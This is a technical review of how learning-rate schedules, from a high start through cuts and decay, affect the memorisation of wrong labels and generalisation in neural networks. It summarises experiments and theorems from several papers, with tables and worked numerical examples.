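Experiments with wrong labels can show memorisation, which the noisy quadratic model leaves out. Researchers who corrupt the labels know which are wrong and what the correct ones are. At any epoch they can count how many mislabelled images the network still classifies correctly and how many it gives the wrong label from the training set. The second count directly measures memorisation, because nothing in a photograph of a cat supports the label "truck".

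*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit and colleagues, 2017) found that networks tend to learn simple patterns, which many examples share, before they fit noise. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) shows the same order in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. At first the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later in training it switched to their wrong labels.

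### High rates, low rates and cuts

Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*, tested how the learning rate affects whether a network fits wrong labels. They replaced each CIFAR-10 label with a random class with probability r. The random class is sometimes the true one, so r = 0.9 makes about 81% of the labels wrong. They trained a 32-layer ResNet for 120 epochs at a constant learning rate. At a rate of 0.02, test accuracy peaked early and then fell gradually as the network fitted the wrong labels. At 0.2, test accuracy stayed high to the end.

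Something about the high learning rate held memorisation back, because the run at 0.2 took larger steps and should have memorised the wrong labels first if memorisation only took time. Tanaka and colleagues trained for 600 epochs, starting at 0.2 and cutting the rate tenfold after epochs 200 and 400. During the high-rate phase, the training loss was higher when more labels were wrong. By the end, the network had fitted the wrong labels even at a noise rate of r = 0.9.

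They also ran a more ordinary schedule of 120 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold after epochs 40 and 80. The results below are averages of five runs, and the best epoch is the one with the highest validation accuracy.

| Labels replaced | Labels still correct | Test accuracy, best epoch | Test accuracy, last epoch | Training images given their true class, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
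| 0% | 100% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| 10% | 91% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 91.1% |
| 30% | 73% | 88.4% | 72.2% | 74.6% |
| 50% | 55% | 85.0% | 55.3% | 57.6% |
| 70% | 37% | 78.4% | 36.6% | 39.6% |
| 90% | 19% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 21.7% |

With wrong labels present, test accuracy began to fall at about epoch 40, when the learning rate was first cut. A network that reproduced every training label would give the true class as often as the labels are correct. On the training images, the final networks came within three percentage points of that share at every noise level. Their test accuracy also ended close to it, so the damage spread to new images, roughly as if the network had copied the label of a similar training image.

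Lin and Bradic (2021), in *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins*, tracked memorisation epoch by epoch. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, and averaged the results over ten runs of 100 epochs. Test accuracy rose until about epoch 20, levelled off until about epoch 40 and then declined as the network memorised wrong labels. After they cut the learning rate at epoch 75, the network memorised many more. Memorisation had begun some 35 epochs earlier, so in this experiment the cut sped it up but did not start it.

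### Why mislabelled examples take over

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the listed label. For each example, gradient descent pushes up the network's score for the listed class with strength 1 − p, where p is that class's current probability. It pushes down the score of every other class with strength equal to that class's probability.

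Take 100 photographs of cats, 80 with the label "cat" and 20 with various wrong labels. Suppose the network gives all of them the same probability of being a cat. The total pushes on the "cat" score are then:

| Probability of "cat" | Upward push from the 80 correct labels | Downward push from the 20 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (start of training) | 72 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 19.8 |

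At the start the correct labels dominate, because there are more of them and they all push the same way. The pushes balance when the predicted probability of "cat" reaches 0.8. A network that could not tell the photographs apart would stop there and still predict "cat" for all 100. But at that point each mislabelled photograph pushes four times as hard as each correctly labelled one, and the pushes cancel only for features that all the photographs share. A large network can also use details found in only one photograph, such as a particular patch of background, and nothing opposes the wrong label along those details.

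Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier. Their data form two clusters in a high-dimensional space, centred on opposite points v and −v, and some labels are random. Early in training the gradient points mostly along v, the direction that separates the true classes, and accuracy against the true labels rises even on the mislabelled examples. Meanwhile, correctly labelled examples contribute less to the gradient over time and mislabelled ones contribute more. Eventually the gradient turns towards directions perpendicular to v. When the number of dimensions is nearly as large as the number of examples, there are enough of these directions for the classifier to fit every wrong label.

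The theorem explains the order of learning but not why a high rate protects against wrong labels. It concerns gradient descent without minibatch noise, and the early phase lasts for a number of steps on the order of 1/η or more, so a larger rate would, if anything, shorten that phase. Minibatch noise probably explains the protection. Fitting a mislabelled photograph requires small, exact adjustments to the weights, and each photograph contributes to only one update per epoch. At a high rate, noise from the other updates disturbs those adjustments. Cutting the rate reduces this noise and lets the adjustments accumulate. This account is consistent with Tanaka and colleagues' finding that training loss stayed high until the cut. Theorists have since proved for simple networks that training with large steps cannot fit noisy labels exactly.

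### Stopping early, or weakening the wrong labels

The simplest defence is early stopping, which keeps the weights from an epoch before memorisation sets in, but that epoch is hard to find without clean labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) compares stopping rules on multilayer perceptrons, plain networks where every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The networks were trained on MNIST digits with 20% to 80% of the labels changed to a wrong class. The table gives the test accuracy lost, in percentage points, compared with stopping at the best epoch.

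| Stopping rule | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last epoch (200) | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Training loss levels off | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Best accuracy on 1,000 held-out images with noisy labels | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Fewest changes in predictions between epochs | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Training loss is almost useless for deciding when to stop, because it keeps falling while the network memorises. Accuracy on a held-out set still peaks near the right epoch, even though the set's labels are just as noisy, because memorising the training set's errors does not help a network predict errors in other images. The last rule needs no held-out data. It stops training when the share of training images whose predicted class changes from one epoch to the next reaches its first minimum.

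Early stopping also prevents the network from learning more from correct labels at a lower learning rate. Lin and Bradic found that an ordinary network's best test accuracy during training was still below that of methods designed for noisy labels. Their own method drops a training example once the network has misclassified it for several epochs in a row.

Tanaka and colleagues used the high-rate phase to repair the labels. They trained for 200 epochs at a constant rate and, from epoch 70, replaced every label with the network's average prediction over the previous ten epochs. Then they reset the weights and trained on the new labels with the same rate cuts after epochs 40 and 80. With half of the original labels replaced at random, the network ended at 89.8% test accuracy. On the unrepaired labels, the same schedule had peaked at 85.0% and finished at 55.3%. The comparison is the clearest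 evidence that the damage comes from wrong labels still in the training set when the rate falls, not from the decay itself.

The best constant rate for the repair phase rose with the amount of noise, from 0.01 with clean labels to 0.12 with 90% of labels replaced. At 70% noise, validation accuracy rose from 79.5% at a rate of 0.005 to 85.5% at 0.08, then fell to 83.8% at 0.2.

Early-learning regularisation, the method of Liu and colleagues, leaves the labels alone and changes the loss. For each image, the method keeps a running average t of the network's past predictions. The loss becomes

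cross-entropy + (λ/n) · Σ log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩)

where p is the current prediction, ⟨p, t⟩ multiplies the two probabilities for each class and adds up the products, and λ sets the strength of the new term. The term falls when the current prediction agrees with the earlier ones, most of which date from before memorisation.

Suppose there are two classes, cat and truck, and the network has consistently given a photograph of a cat a 0.9 probability of being a cat. If the label is "truck", cross-entropy pushes the "cat" score down with strength 0.9, and the new term pushes it up with strength 0.4λ. At λ = 2 the net downward push is only 0.1. If the label is "cat", cross-entropy pushes the score up with strength 0.1, and the new term raises this to 0.9 at the same λ. The method weakens the effect of mislabelled examples and lets correctly labelled ones keep influencing training after the network has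 learned them.

On CIFAR-10 with 80% label noise, a ResNet-34 reached 53.8% test accuracy with plain cross-entropy and 73.9% with the regulariser. Switching the regularised network to cosine decay raised this to 80.7%. At 20% noise, the corresponding accuracies were 87.0%, 91.2% and 92.1%. So once the regulariser had removed most of the wrong labels' influence, a well-chosen decay schedule improved accuracy, as it does on clean data.

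### The proposal to cut sharply

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels*, recommend cutting the learning rate more than usual to defend against wrong labels. They keep it at 0.1 until the training loss stabilises, then drop it in one step to 1% of that value. They make a second sharp cut a few epochs later and train for 200 epochs in total.

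In line with the earlier work, Kang and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with 80% label noise at a constant rate of 0.1 lowered its loss on correctly labelled images, while its loss on mislabelled ones stayed high. At a constant 0.001, it fitted the mislabelled images faster. But they argue that the network needs a lower rate at some point to learn complex patterns from the correct labels. In their comparison, a sharp cut in the rate gave better test accuracy than a gradual cosine decay and ended in a flatter minimum.

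They tested the schedule separately from the other two parts of their recipe, stronger data augmentation and a running average of the weights. On CIFAR-100 with 80% noise, the baseline reached 31.8% test accuracy. The sharp learning-rate cut alone raised it to 41.2%, the largest gain from any single part, and all three together gave 47.8%. This seems to contradict the results of Tanaka and colleagues, whose networks lost accuracy in every run where they cut the learning rate and kept training with wrong labels.

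The time spent at an intermediate rate may explain much of the difference. Tanaka and colleagues' 120-epoch schedule trained the network for 40 epochs at 0.02 and another 40 at 0.002. Multiplying each rate by its number of epochs and adding the results gives 0.88, a rough measure of how far the weights could still move. For the sharp schedule, assume five epochs at 0.001 and then another cut to 1%, with 100 epochs at 0.00001. The total is 0.006, about 150 times smaller, which lets the weights settle quickly but move little further. In the noisy quadratic model, a steep direction settles within a few steps of a cut, so a short low-rate phase could capture most of the benefit of decay before the network memorises many individual images.

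The number of epochs after the learning-rate cut cannot be the whole explanation. Lin and Bradic's runs had only 25 epochs left after the cut at epoch 75, yet their network still memorised many more wrong labels. That network had started memorising long before the cut, whereas the one in Kang and colleagues' comparison at 0.1 was still resisting memorisation. The size of the cut, the state of the network when it happens and the number of epochs that follow probably all matter. The studies differ in dataset, network and augmentation, so comparing them cannot separate these effects.

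### Memorisation without any cut

Networks trained at a constant learning rate can still memorise wrong labels. In their main experiments, Baygorrea and Gomes trained perceptrons with about 670,000 weights on MNIST for 200 epochs. They used Adam at a constant rate of 0.001, with batches of 256 images and ten runs for each noise level. At epoch 5, with 40% of the labels wrong, the networks gave the true class for 95.7% of the mislabelled images. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12. By epoch 200, the networks had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels at every noise level from 20% to 80%. With 40% of the labels wrong, test accuracy fell from a peak of 96.5% to 65.9%.

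These runs follow the order Arpit and colleagues reported, but they show that a constant learning rate too low to prevent memorisation only delays it. Tanaka and colleagues' run at a constant 0.02 had the same outcome. Adam rescales its steps, so its rate of 0.001 is not comparable with 0.2 for SGD. Baygorrea and Gomes used only the Adam rate of 0.001 in their main experiments, so their results do not show whether a higher constant rate would have held memorisation back.

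Decay still made a small difference. With Adam at a constant rate, the networks trained with wrong labels came close to 99.9% training accuracy, but none reached it. With a cosine schedule, those with up to 60% wrong labels reached it, so the falling rate let them fit the last few per cent of wrong labels that the constant rate had not fitted. SGD with momentum at a rate of 0.01 reached 99.9% at every noise level, typically between epochs 113 and 122.

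In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found a case where even the order reverses. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. The training set was half of the 12,769 possible sums, some with wrong answers, and every update used the whole set. At the start of training, the networks fitted wrong answers slightly faster than correct ones, and the gap was larger when fewer answers were wrong. The pattern appeared with four optimisers.

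Their explanation starts from the combined gradient of the two groups. Each group's loss falls in proportion to the inner product of its own gradient with the combined one. Suppose 80 correctly labelled examples have a gradient with squared length 100, 20 wrongly labelled ones have a gradient with squared length 50, and the two gradients conflict slightly, with an inner product of −10. The correct group's loss then falls in proportion to 100 − 10 = 90, or about 1.1 per example, and the wrong group's in proportion to 50 − 10 = 40, or 2 per example. The smaller group can therefore make more progress per example even though the larger group determines most of the combined gradient's direction.

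In a three-layer network trained on MNIST with 5% wrong labels, the effect lasted for only one full-batch update. After that update, accuracy was 10.9% on the mislabelled images, about what guessing among ten digits gives, and 2.9% on the correctly labelled ones. After the second update, it was 6.5% and 46.3%. Liu and Lu also expect small batches to weaken or remove the early lead of the mislabelled images, because each batch contains different wrong labels and a step that fits one batch's errors rarely helps with the next. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary minibatch training on images.

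The arithmetic networks show a limit of early stopping. They quickly reached 100% training accuracy, wrong answers included, but their test accuracy rose substantially only much later. Stopping at the first sign of memorisation would have ended training before the networks' answers reflected the rule. Liu and Lu also found that, in this task, networks that performed badly had still learned the rule, but memorised errors obscured it. When they kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights, test accuracy became nearly perfect, even with 80% of the training answers wrong.

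### Consistent errors and deliberate corruption

Most of the wrong labels discussed so far were random. Someone who corrupts labels on purpose, a form of data poisoning, can make the errors follow a pattern. None of the experiments here involved an attacker, but several used consistent errors, and a high learning rate appears to protect less well against those.

If networks learn shared patterns first, they should also learn an error early if many images share it. Baygorrea and Gomes changed 40% of the labels for each digit to the next digit up, so that some 3s were labelled 4. After one epoch the networks already agreed with 21% of the wrong labels, compared with 0.8% when the errors were random. Most of this agreement was not memorisation of single images, because the networks predicted the next digit about as often for correctly labelled images of the same class. In a more extreme test,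 every label was replaced with a random incorrect digit. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing, because the networks had learned to avoid the correct digit.

Tanaka and colleagues grouped CIFAR-10 images by the features of a network trained on ImageNet and labelled the groups, which left 37.5% of the labels wrong. The training loss was still lower than with 30% of the labels replaced at random. Their repair method hardly corrected the wrong labels, because a network could easily predict the errors from the images.

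Naturally occurring errors also follow patterns. Clothing1M contains a million shop photographs labelled from sellers' text, and only about 62% of the labels are right. Tanaka and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained network on it for ten epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold after the fifth. Test accuracy was 69.2% at the best epoch and 66.8% at the last. The decline is much smaller than on CIFAR-10 with random labels, but the runs were much shorter.

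By this reasoning, a high initial learning rate would do little against an attacker who relabels one class consistently, because the false rule is simple and shared by many examples. It might do more against scattered errors. These are inferences from experiments with synthetic noise, none of which tested an attacker who chooses which images to mislabel.

### Flipping labels afresh at every step

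A wrong label does damage because it stays the same, so its error pushes the network in the same direction every time the network sees the image. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) flipped a small, newly chosen share of the labels at each training step and found that these random flips reduced memorisation.

In a two-class problem, one image's label might flip in 10% of steps. In the other 90%, the correct label pushes the network towards the true class with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. The flipped label pushes back with strength p. The average pushes cancel at p = 0.9, so the network gains nothing by becoming more certain than that, even if it could use details peculiar to this image.

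Huang and colleagues proved that flipping some labels at random at each training step can lower test error when each example combines a weak class-dependent signal with a large amount of random noise. Standard gradient descent drove the training loss as low as desired by memorising the input noise, but its test error stayed at 24% or more. With the flips, the training loss stayed well above zero, but memorisation levelled off while the network kept learning the signal, and test error became very small when the inputs had enough dimensions. In an experiment with 200 examples of 2,000 dimensions and a 10% flip rate, the training loss stayed around 0.5 while test accuracy rose steadily.

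The theorem requires a small learning rate, so the protection comes from the flips and not from large steps. It concerns memorised noise in the inputs, and the original labels are all correct. On a subset of CIFAR-10 images with added high-frequency noise, a VGG-16 network trained with fresh flips beat one trained normally, by a margin that grew with the amount of input noise.

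## The order in which patterns are learned, 2019 to 2024

The starting rate also matters on clean data. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (2020, first version presented in 2019), Li, Wei and Ma trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 from starting rates of 0.1 and 0.01, with weight decay but no data augmentation. The 0.01 run had higher training and validation accuracy until the first rate cut, at epoch 60, after which the 0.1 run overtook it. In 200-epoch runs that multiplied the rate by 0.2 at epochs 60, 120 and 150, the final validation accuracy was 90.41% from a start of 0.1 and 84.93% from a start of 0.01, with one run each.

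Between epochs 60 and 120, the winning network trained at a learning rate of 0.02, twice the losing network's starting rate. So the result depends on the network's training history as well as its current rate.

### Two tests of the settling account

In 2019 Kaichao You and colleagues tested both older explanations of learning-rate decay with a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. They first removed gradient noise by using the whole training set in every batch, and cut the rate at different epochs. The cuts barely improved training loss or test accuracy, whenever they came.

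You et al. attributed this to the network's high curvature. The top eigenvalue was around 200, which limits the stable learning rate to about 0.01, and the loss diverged when they raised the rate slightly. They argued that a full-batch run either converges or diverges, so it never oscillates around a minimum in a way that lowering the rate could fix. In later work on the edge of stability, Cohen et al. found that full-batch runs can oscillate for a long time without diverging, which weakens this explanation but doesn't affect the experimental result.

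The second test used ordinary minibatches. If a high rate only makes the weights less likely to be in a good minimum at any moment, a long run should sometimes reach one before the rate is cut, and the best accuracy before the cut should match the best accuracy after it. Kaichao You and colleagues found a clear gap instead. Without a cut, accuracy levelled off and fluctuated, staying well below what the other runs reached after theirs.

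This is strong evidence against the idea that a run occasionally reaches the right place, but weaker evidence against a noise floor. In the noisy quadratic model with λ = σ = 1 and normally distributed errors, a single weight trained at a rate of 0.1 has a loss below 0.0025, the floor for a rate of 0.01, about a quarter of the time. With 100 such independent weights, the chance that their total loss drops to a tenth of its average is practically zero. A network with millions of weights could therefore have a noise floor and still never reach the lower level by chance. But a noise floor does not explain why the curves cross. A run that starts at a low rate should be slow, but a noise floor gives no reason to expect it to end up worse on new images.

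### A theorem about two kinds of pattern

Li, Wei and Ma proposed that the initial learning rate changes the order in which a network learns patterns, and that this order determines how many examples the network learns each pattern from. They proved this for a two-layer network on artificial data with labels +1 and −1. Each input has two halves, each with d numbers.

The first half can contain a *noisy pattern*, made of random numbers shifted slightly along a hidden direction, one way for class +1 and the other way for class −1. A straight boundary separates the two classes, but the network needs many examples to find the hidden direction among the random variation.

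The second half can hold a *memorisable pattern*. It is one of three nearly identical vectors, z − ζ, z and z + ζ, multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. The middle vector has the label +1 and the outer two have the label −1. A few examples are enough to identify the whole pattern, but no straight boundary can separate the middle vector from the outer two.

Two rectified units can separate z = (1, 0) from its neighbours z + ζ and z − ζ, where ζ = (0, 0.1). A unit with weights (−0.05, 1) outputs 0.05 for z + ζ and zero for the other two vectors, and a unit with weights (−0.05, −1) does the same for z − ζ. Subtracting both outputs from a positive constant below 0.05 gives z a positive score and its neighbours negative scores.

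In the simplified version of the theorem, 20% of the examples contain only the memorisable pattern, 20% contain only the noisy pattern, and 60% contain both.

Li, Wei and Ma add random Gaussian noise to every gradient as a stand-in for minibatch error, and the noise that builds up in the weights grows with the learning rate. When training starts at a high rate, this noise keeps switching units on and off. If it moves the first weight of the unit above from −0.05 to 0.05, the unit responds to z as well as to z + ζ and can't help tell them apart. Li, Wei and Ma proved that, under this noise, the network's score for z stays almost equal to the average of its scores for z − ζ and z + ζ, so if both of those scores are negative, the score for z is too. The network can still learn the noisy pattern, because a good straight boundary exists whichever units are on.

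The network therefore learns the noisy pattern first, from all 40,000 examples that contain it. It can only guess on the 10,000 examples that contain just the memorisable pattern. Guessing between two classes gives a loss of log 2, or 0.69, so the training loss stalls near 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.14. After the learning-rate cut, the noise in new updates is much smaller, and the network learns the memorisable pattern from those 10,000 examples, which are plenty because the pattern varies so little. Most units also stay on or off as they were before the cut. The share that changes is at most of the order of the square root of the ratio of the new rate to the old, or about a tenth for a hundredfold cut, so the network keeps what it learned earlier.

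A run that starts at the low rate learns the memorisable pattern almost at once, from 40,000 examples. The 30,000 examples with both patterns then have a low loss and hardly contribute to the gradient, so the network has to learn the noisy pattern almost entirely from the 10,000 examples that contain only that pattern.

| Training | Examples that teach the noisy pattern | Examples that teach the memorisable pattern |
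|---|---|---|
| High rate, then a cut | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Low rate throughout | 10,000 | 40,000 |

In the proof, the error on the noisy pattern after a high-rate start scales roughly as √(d/n) for n examples. With d = 400, this gives 0.1 for 40,000 examples. If a low-rate start learned the pattern from only 10,000 examples, the error would double to 0.2.

The formal theorem uses a more lopsided split. It sets p, the share of examples with only the noisy pattern, at about κ²/2, where κ = √(d/N) and N is the number of examples. This gives about d/2 such examples, too few to locate a direction in d dimensions. With a high rate followed by a cut, the test error is at most of order pκ · log(1/ε), where ε is how close the training loss must come to its stalling level before the cut. With a low rate throughout, the error is at least of order p. For N = 50,000 and d = 500, κ is 0.1 and p is 0.5%,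 so only 250 examples have the noisy pattern alone. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bounds are then 0.05% for the high initial rate and 0.5% for the low rate. The low-rate network misclassifies a fixed fraction of these rare cases, while the network that starts with a high rate misclassifies far fewer.

### A patch on CIFAR-10 images

Li, Wei and Ma tested whether the same thing can happen in a real network by adding a memorisable patch of 7 by 7 pixels to the centre of some CIFAR-10 images. Each patch combined a shared random pattern with a faint addition that depended on the class. Of the 50,000 training images, 10,000 never had a patch. Each time one of the other 40,000 came up in training, it appeared as the patch alone with probability 0.2 and as the photograph with the patch on top with probability 0.8.

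They trained a wide ResNet for 60 epochs, with a learning rate of either 0.004 throughout or 0.1 cut to 0.004 at epoch 30. The low-rate network memorised the patch very quickly, while the other did so only after the cut. The table gives accuracy on validation images without a patch and includes control runs on clean data.

| Training images | 0.004 throughout | High rate, then a cut |
|---|---|---|
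| 50,000 clean images | about 83% | about 90% |
| 10,000 clean images | 65% | 76% |
| 50,000 images, 40,000 of them with the patch | 69.89% | 87.61% |

The patch lowered the low-rate network's accuracy by about 13 points and the high-rate network's by only two or three. With the patch present, the low-rate network did little better than if it had been trained on only the 10,000 clean images, as the theorem predicts. The experiment shows that the starting rate can reverse the order of learning when a suitable pattern is added to the images, but it doesn't show that ordinary photographs contain such patterns. The 7-point gap on clean images might have the same cause, but Li, Wei and Ma did not identify any memorisable pattern in unmodified CIFAR-10.

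If noise in the units delays memorisation, adding such noise should help a network that trains at a low rate. Li, Wei and Ma added Gaussian noise before every rectified unit and left the rest of the low-rate recipe unchanged. On unmodified CIFAR-10, validation accuracy rose from 84.93% to 89.65%, which closed most of the gap to the high-rate run's 90.41%. The noise shrank by 0.5% at every update, so it fell to 1% of its initial strength after about 920 updates, or under three epochs at a batch size of 128. Brief noise at the start of training seems to have been enough, although this too rests on a single run. In the patch experiment, they reduced the noise only after epoch 30 of 60, and it raised the low-rate network's accuracy on clean images from 69.89% to 81.36%.

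### Simple, complex and noisy patterns

You and colleagues reached a similar explanation in the same year by a different method. They proposed that a high learning rate keeps the network from memorising noisy data and that cutting the rate lets it learn complex patterns. To test this, they built a ten-class dataset in which they could measure complexity, defined as the entropy of the inputs within a class, which rises with the number of different patterns the class contains. Half of the examples carry simple patterns, 10 per class, for a complexity of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The other half carry complex patterns, 100 per class, for a complexity of about 6.6 bits. The two kinds enter a wide ResNet through different input channels.

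The network learned the simple patterns quickly at the high rate. Most of the jump in accuracy after each cut in the rate came from the complex patterns. You et al. also trained at constant rates equal to the schedule's three rates, and the lower the rate, the more of the complex patterns the network learned. On these clean data, a low constant rate reached about the same accuracy as the decaying schedule, so the high-rate phase seemed only to save time.

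When 10% of the data was noisy, the network trained at a low constant rate fitted more of the noisy examples and did worse on the complex patterns than the network trained with decay. In this experiment, the high-rate phase helped only when the data contained noise that was harmful to memorise.

This only partly fits the experiments with wrong labels. In those of Tanaka and colleagues, test accuracy began to fall at the first cut in the learning rate. The two results involve different comparisons, since a network trained with a decaying rate can do better than one trained at a low constant rate and still be worse than it was before the last cut.

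Real images don't come sorted into simple and complex patterns, so You and colleagues tested their idea indirectly. If later stages of training teach more complex patterns, what the network learns in those stages should be less useful for other tasks. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, cut the learning rate twice, and saved the network at each of the three stages. They then reused each saved network on other image datasets, either freezing its features or continuing to train them. They measured transferability as the gain in accuracy on the new dataset divided by the gain on ImageNet over the same stage. The table gives the results with frozen features.

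| Dataset | Accuracy after stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Transferability of stage 2 | Transferability of stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 54.01% | 69.33% | 75.91% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Caltech256 (general objects) | 74.10% | 79.79% | 81.95% | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 58.11% | 63.95% | 66.09% | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| MITIndoors (indoor scenes) | 61.34% | 67.54% | 69.78% | 0.40 | 0.34 |
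| Sketch250 (drawings) | 64.34% | 64.58% | 64.18% | 0.02 | −0.06 |

Transferability falls from stage 2 to stage 3 on every dataset, as predicted, and the drawings, which look least like ImageNet photographs, gain nothing from the later stages. But the differences are small. With continued training, transferability on the bird dataset fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. Accuracy also gets harder to improve as it rises, which alone could explain some of the decline.

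People often summarise both papers as showing that networks learn simple patterns first at high learning rates, but the papers use different terms, with different meanings, for what networks learn at low rates.

| | Li, Wei and Ma | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learned at a high rate | "Hard-to-generalize, easier-to-fit" patterns: very variable, but separable by a straight boundary | Simple patterns: few variants per class |
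| Learned at a low rate | "Easy-to-generalize, hard-to-fit" patterns: almost no variation, but no straight boundary | Complex patterns: many variants per class; also noisy data |
| Harm from starting low | The network learns the variable pattern from too few examples | The network memorises noisy examples |

The memorisable pattern in the theorem would count as simple by the entropy measure of You and colleagues, because each class contains only one or two vectors at different scales. The noisy pattern would count as complex. By that measure, the order in the theorem is the reverse of the one You and colleagues observed. "Noisy" also changes meaning, from a useful pattern buried in random variation in the theorem to examples that the network ought to ignore in the experiment. The two accounts share a narrower claim, that a low rate lets the network fit some examples early in a way that spoils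 what it learns from the rest.

### Decay on a convex loss

*Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems* (Nakkiran, 2020) uses a linear regression in two dimensions to show that lowering the learning rate during training can improve generalisation even when the loss is convex. Li, Wei and Ma had considered it crucial to their result that the loss of a neural network is non-convex, meaning that it has many separate valleys. A strongly convex loss, such as a bowl, has a single minimum, so one might expect the route there not to matter.

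Each input is one of two unit vectors, e₁ or e₂, with equal probability, and the label is an exact linear function of it. The model has two weights. Call their distances from the correct values a and b. The expected loss on new data is

½a² + ½b²

Now draw three training examples. With probability 3/4, two of them are of one kind and one of the other. If e₁ comes up twice, the training loss is

⅔a² + ⅓b²

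Both losses are zero at the same point, but the training loss gives too much weight to a. Suppose training stops once the training loss reaches 0.01. If all the remaining error is in a, then a² = 0.015 and the test loss is 0.0075. If it is all in b, then b² = 0.03 and the test loss is 0.015, twice as high.

The learning rate determines which of these happens. With a very small rate, a shrinks twice as fast as b on a logarithmic scale because its direction is twice as steep. If both start at 1, a therefore stays equal to b², and training stops when b is about 0.168 and a is about 0.028.

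With a large rate η, each step multiplies a by 1 − 4η/3 and b by 1 − 2η/3. At η = 1.5, the stability threshold, these factors are −1 and 0. The first step removes the error in b, while a changes sign at every step without shrinking. Cutting the rate to a very small value then lets a shrink.

| Stage | a | b | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Very small rate throughout, at the stop | 0.028 | 0.168 | 0.01 | 0.0146 |
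| After one or more steps at 1.5 | 1 or −1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| The same, then a very small rate, at the stop | about 0.12 in size | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0075 |

In three quarters of cases, learning-rate decay halves the test loss at the same training loss, even with no minibatch noise and a single minimum. In the remaining quarter, all three training examples are the same and both schedules end at the same point. The large initial step cannot make progress in the steep direction, so the network fits the flat direction first. This helps when the training sample exaggerates the steep direction.

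Li, Wei and Ma's argument still holds for a run that reaches the minimum, where the difference between the schedules disappears. Nakkiran's example depends on stopping earlier, as training with cross-entropy always does, because that loss never reaches zero. Nakkiran considers the two mechanisms compatible and points out that the loss of a real network, unlike that of the example, has many valleys. Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi (2022), in *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods*, found that a large rate also helps in a wider class of convex problems, again using plain gradient descent without random noise.

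So learning-rate decay can improve generalisation even in convex problems. It is less clear whether Nakkiran's mechanism matters much in real networks. The mechanism needs no gradient noise, so it should also work with full batches, but You and colleagues found that cutting the learning rate brought almost no benefit in that setting.

### Oscillation and label noise

The weight's jumping does not itself help learning in Nakkiran's example, but it does in a network that Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied in *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*. In their artificial data, every example contains a weak signal, such as the shape of an object, and most also contain a strong one, such as a typical background. At a low learning rate, a small convolutional network fits the training examples through the strong signal. Its errors then vanish and learning stops,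 so it fails on new examples that lack the strong signal.

At a high learning rate, the network's output keeps overshooting the target and falling back. Each step multiplies a unit's response to a signal by 1 plus an amount proportional to the current error and to the squared length of the signal. Suppose the response to the strong signal grows by a factor of 1.5 in one step and shrinks by the same factor in the next, so the amounts added to 1 are +0.5 and −0.33. For a weak signal with a tenth of the squared length, these amounts are +0.05 and −0.033, so its response grows by a factor of 1.015 over the two steps, and about 4.4-fold over 100 such pairs. Lu and colleagues proved that this growth lets the network classify new examples by the weak signal alone.

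They attribute the benefit of a high learning rate to overshooting, whereas Li, Wei and Ma attribute it to random noise. But in both accounts, a network trained at a low rate fits each example using whichever pattern works fastest and then learns nothing more from it.

The kind of noise matters too. Li, Wei and Ma used Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction as a simplification. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2020) found in *Shape Matters* that such noise is a poor substitute for the gradient noise from small batches. They trained a VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 with large batches, which have little gradient noise. Adding Gaussian noise at the best strength improved the validation error by only about 2%, while randomly perturbing the labels at each step improved it by about 15%, as much as going back to small batches.

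Label noise and Gaussian noise have different effects on a model whose prediction is the sum of vᵢ² · xᵢ over many inputs xᵢ, only a few of which matter. Perturbing a label changes each weight vᵢ by a random amount proportional to vᵢ itself. If the perturbation multiplies a weight by 1.1 or 0.9 at each step, then 100 steps of each leave it at 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its starting value. Weights on useless inputs therefore decay towards zero, while the training signal maintains the useful ones. The strength of Gaussian noise doesn't depend on the weight, so it doesn't cause this decay.

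HaoChen and colleagues proved that training with label noise recovers the correct weights when the learning rate falls in three stages. The last rate has to shrink with the square of the allowed error, because the noise would otherwise keep the useful weights from settling. In the same model, the weights have no stable distribution under Gaussian noise when there are at most a third as many examples as input dimensions.

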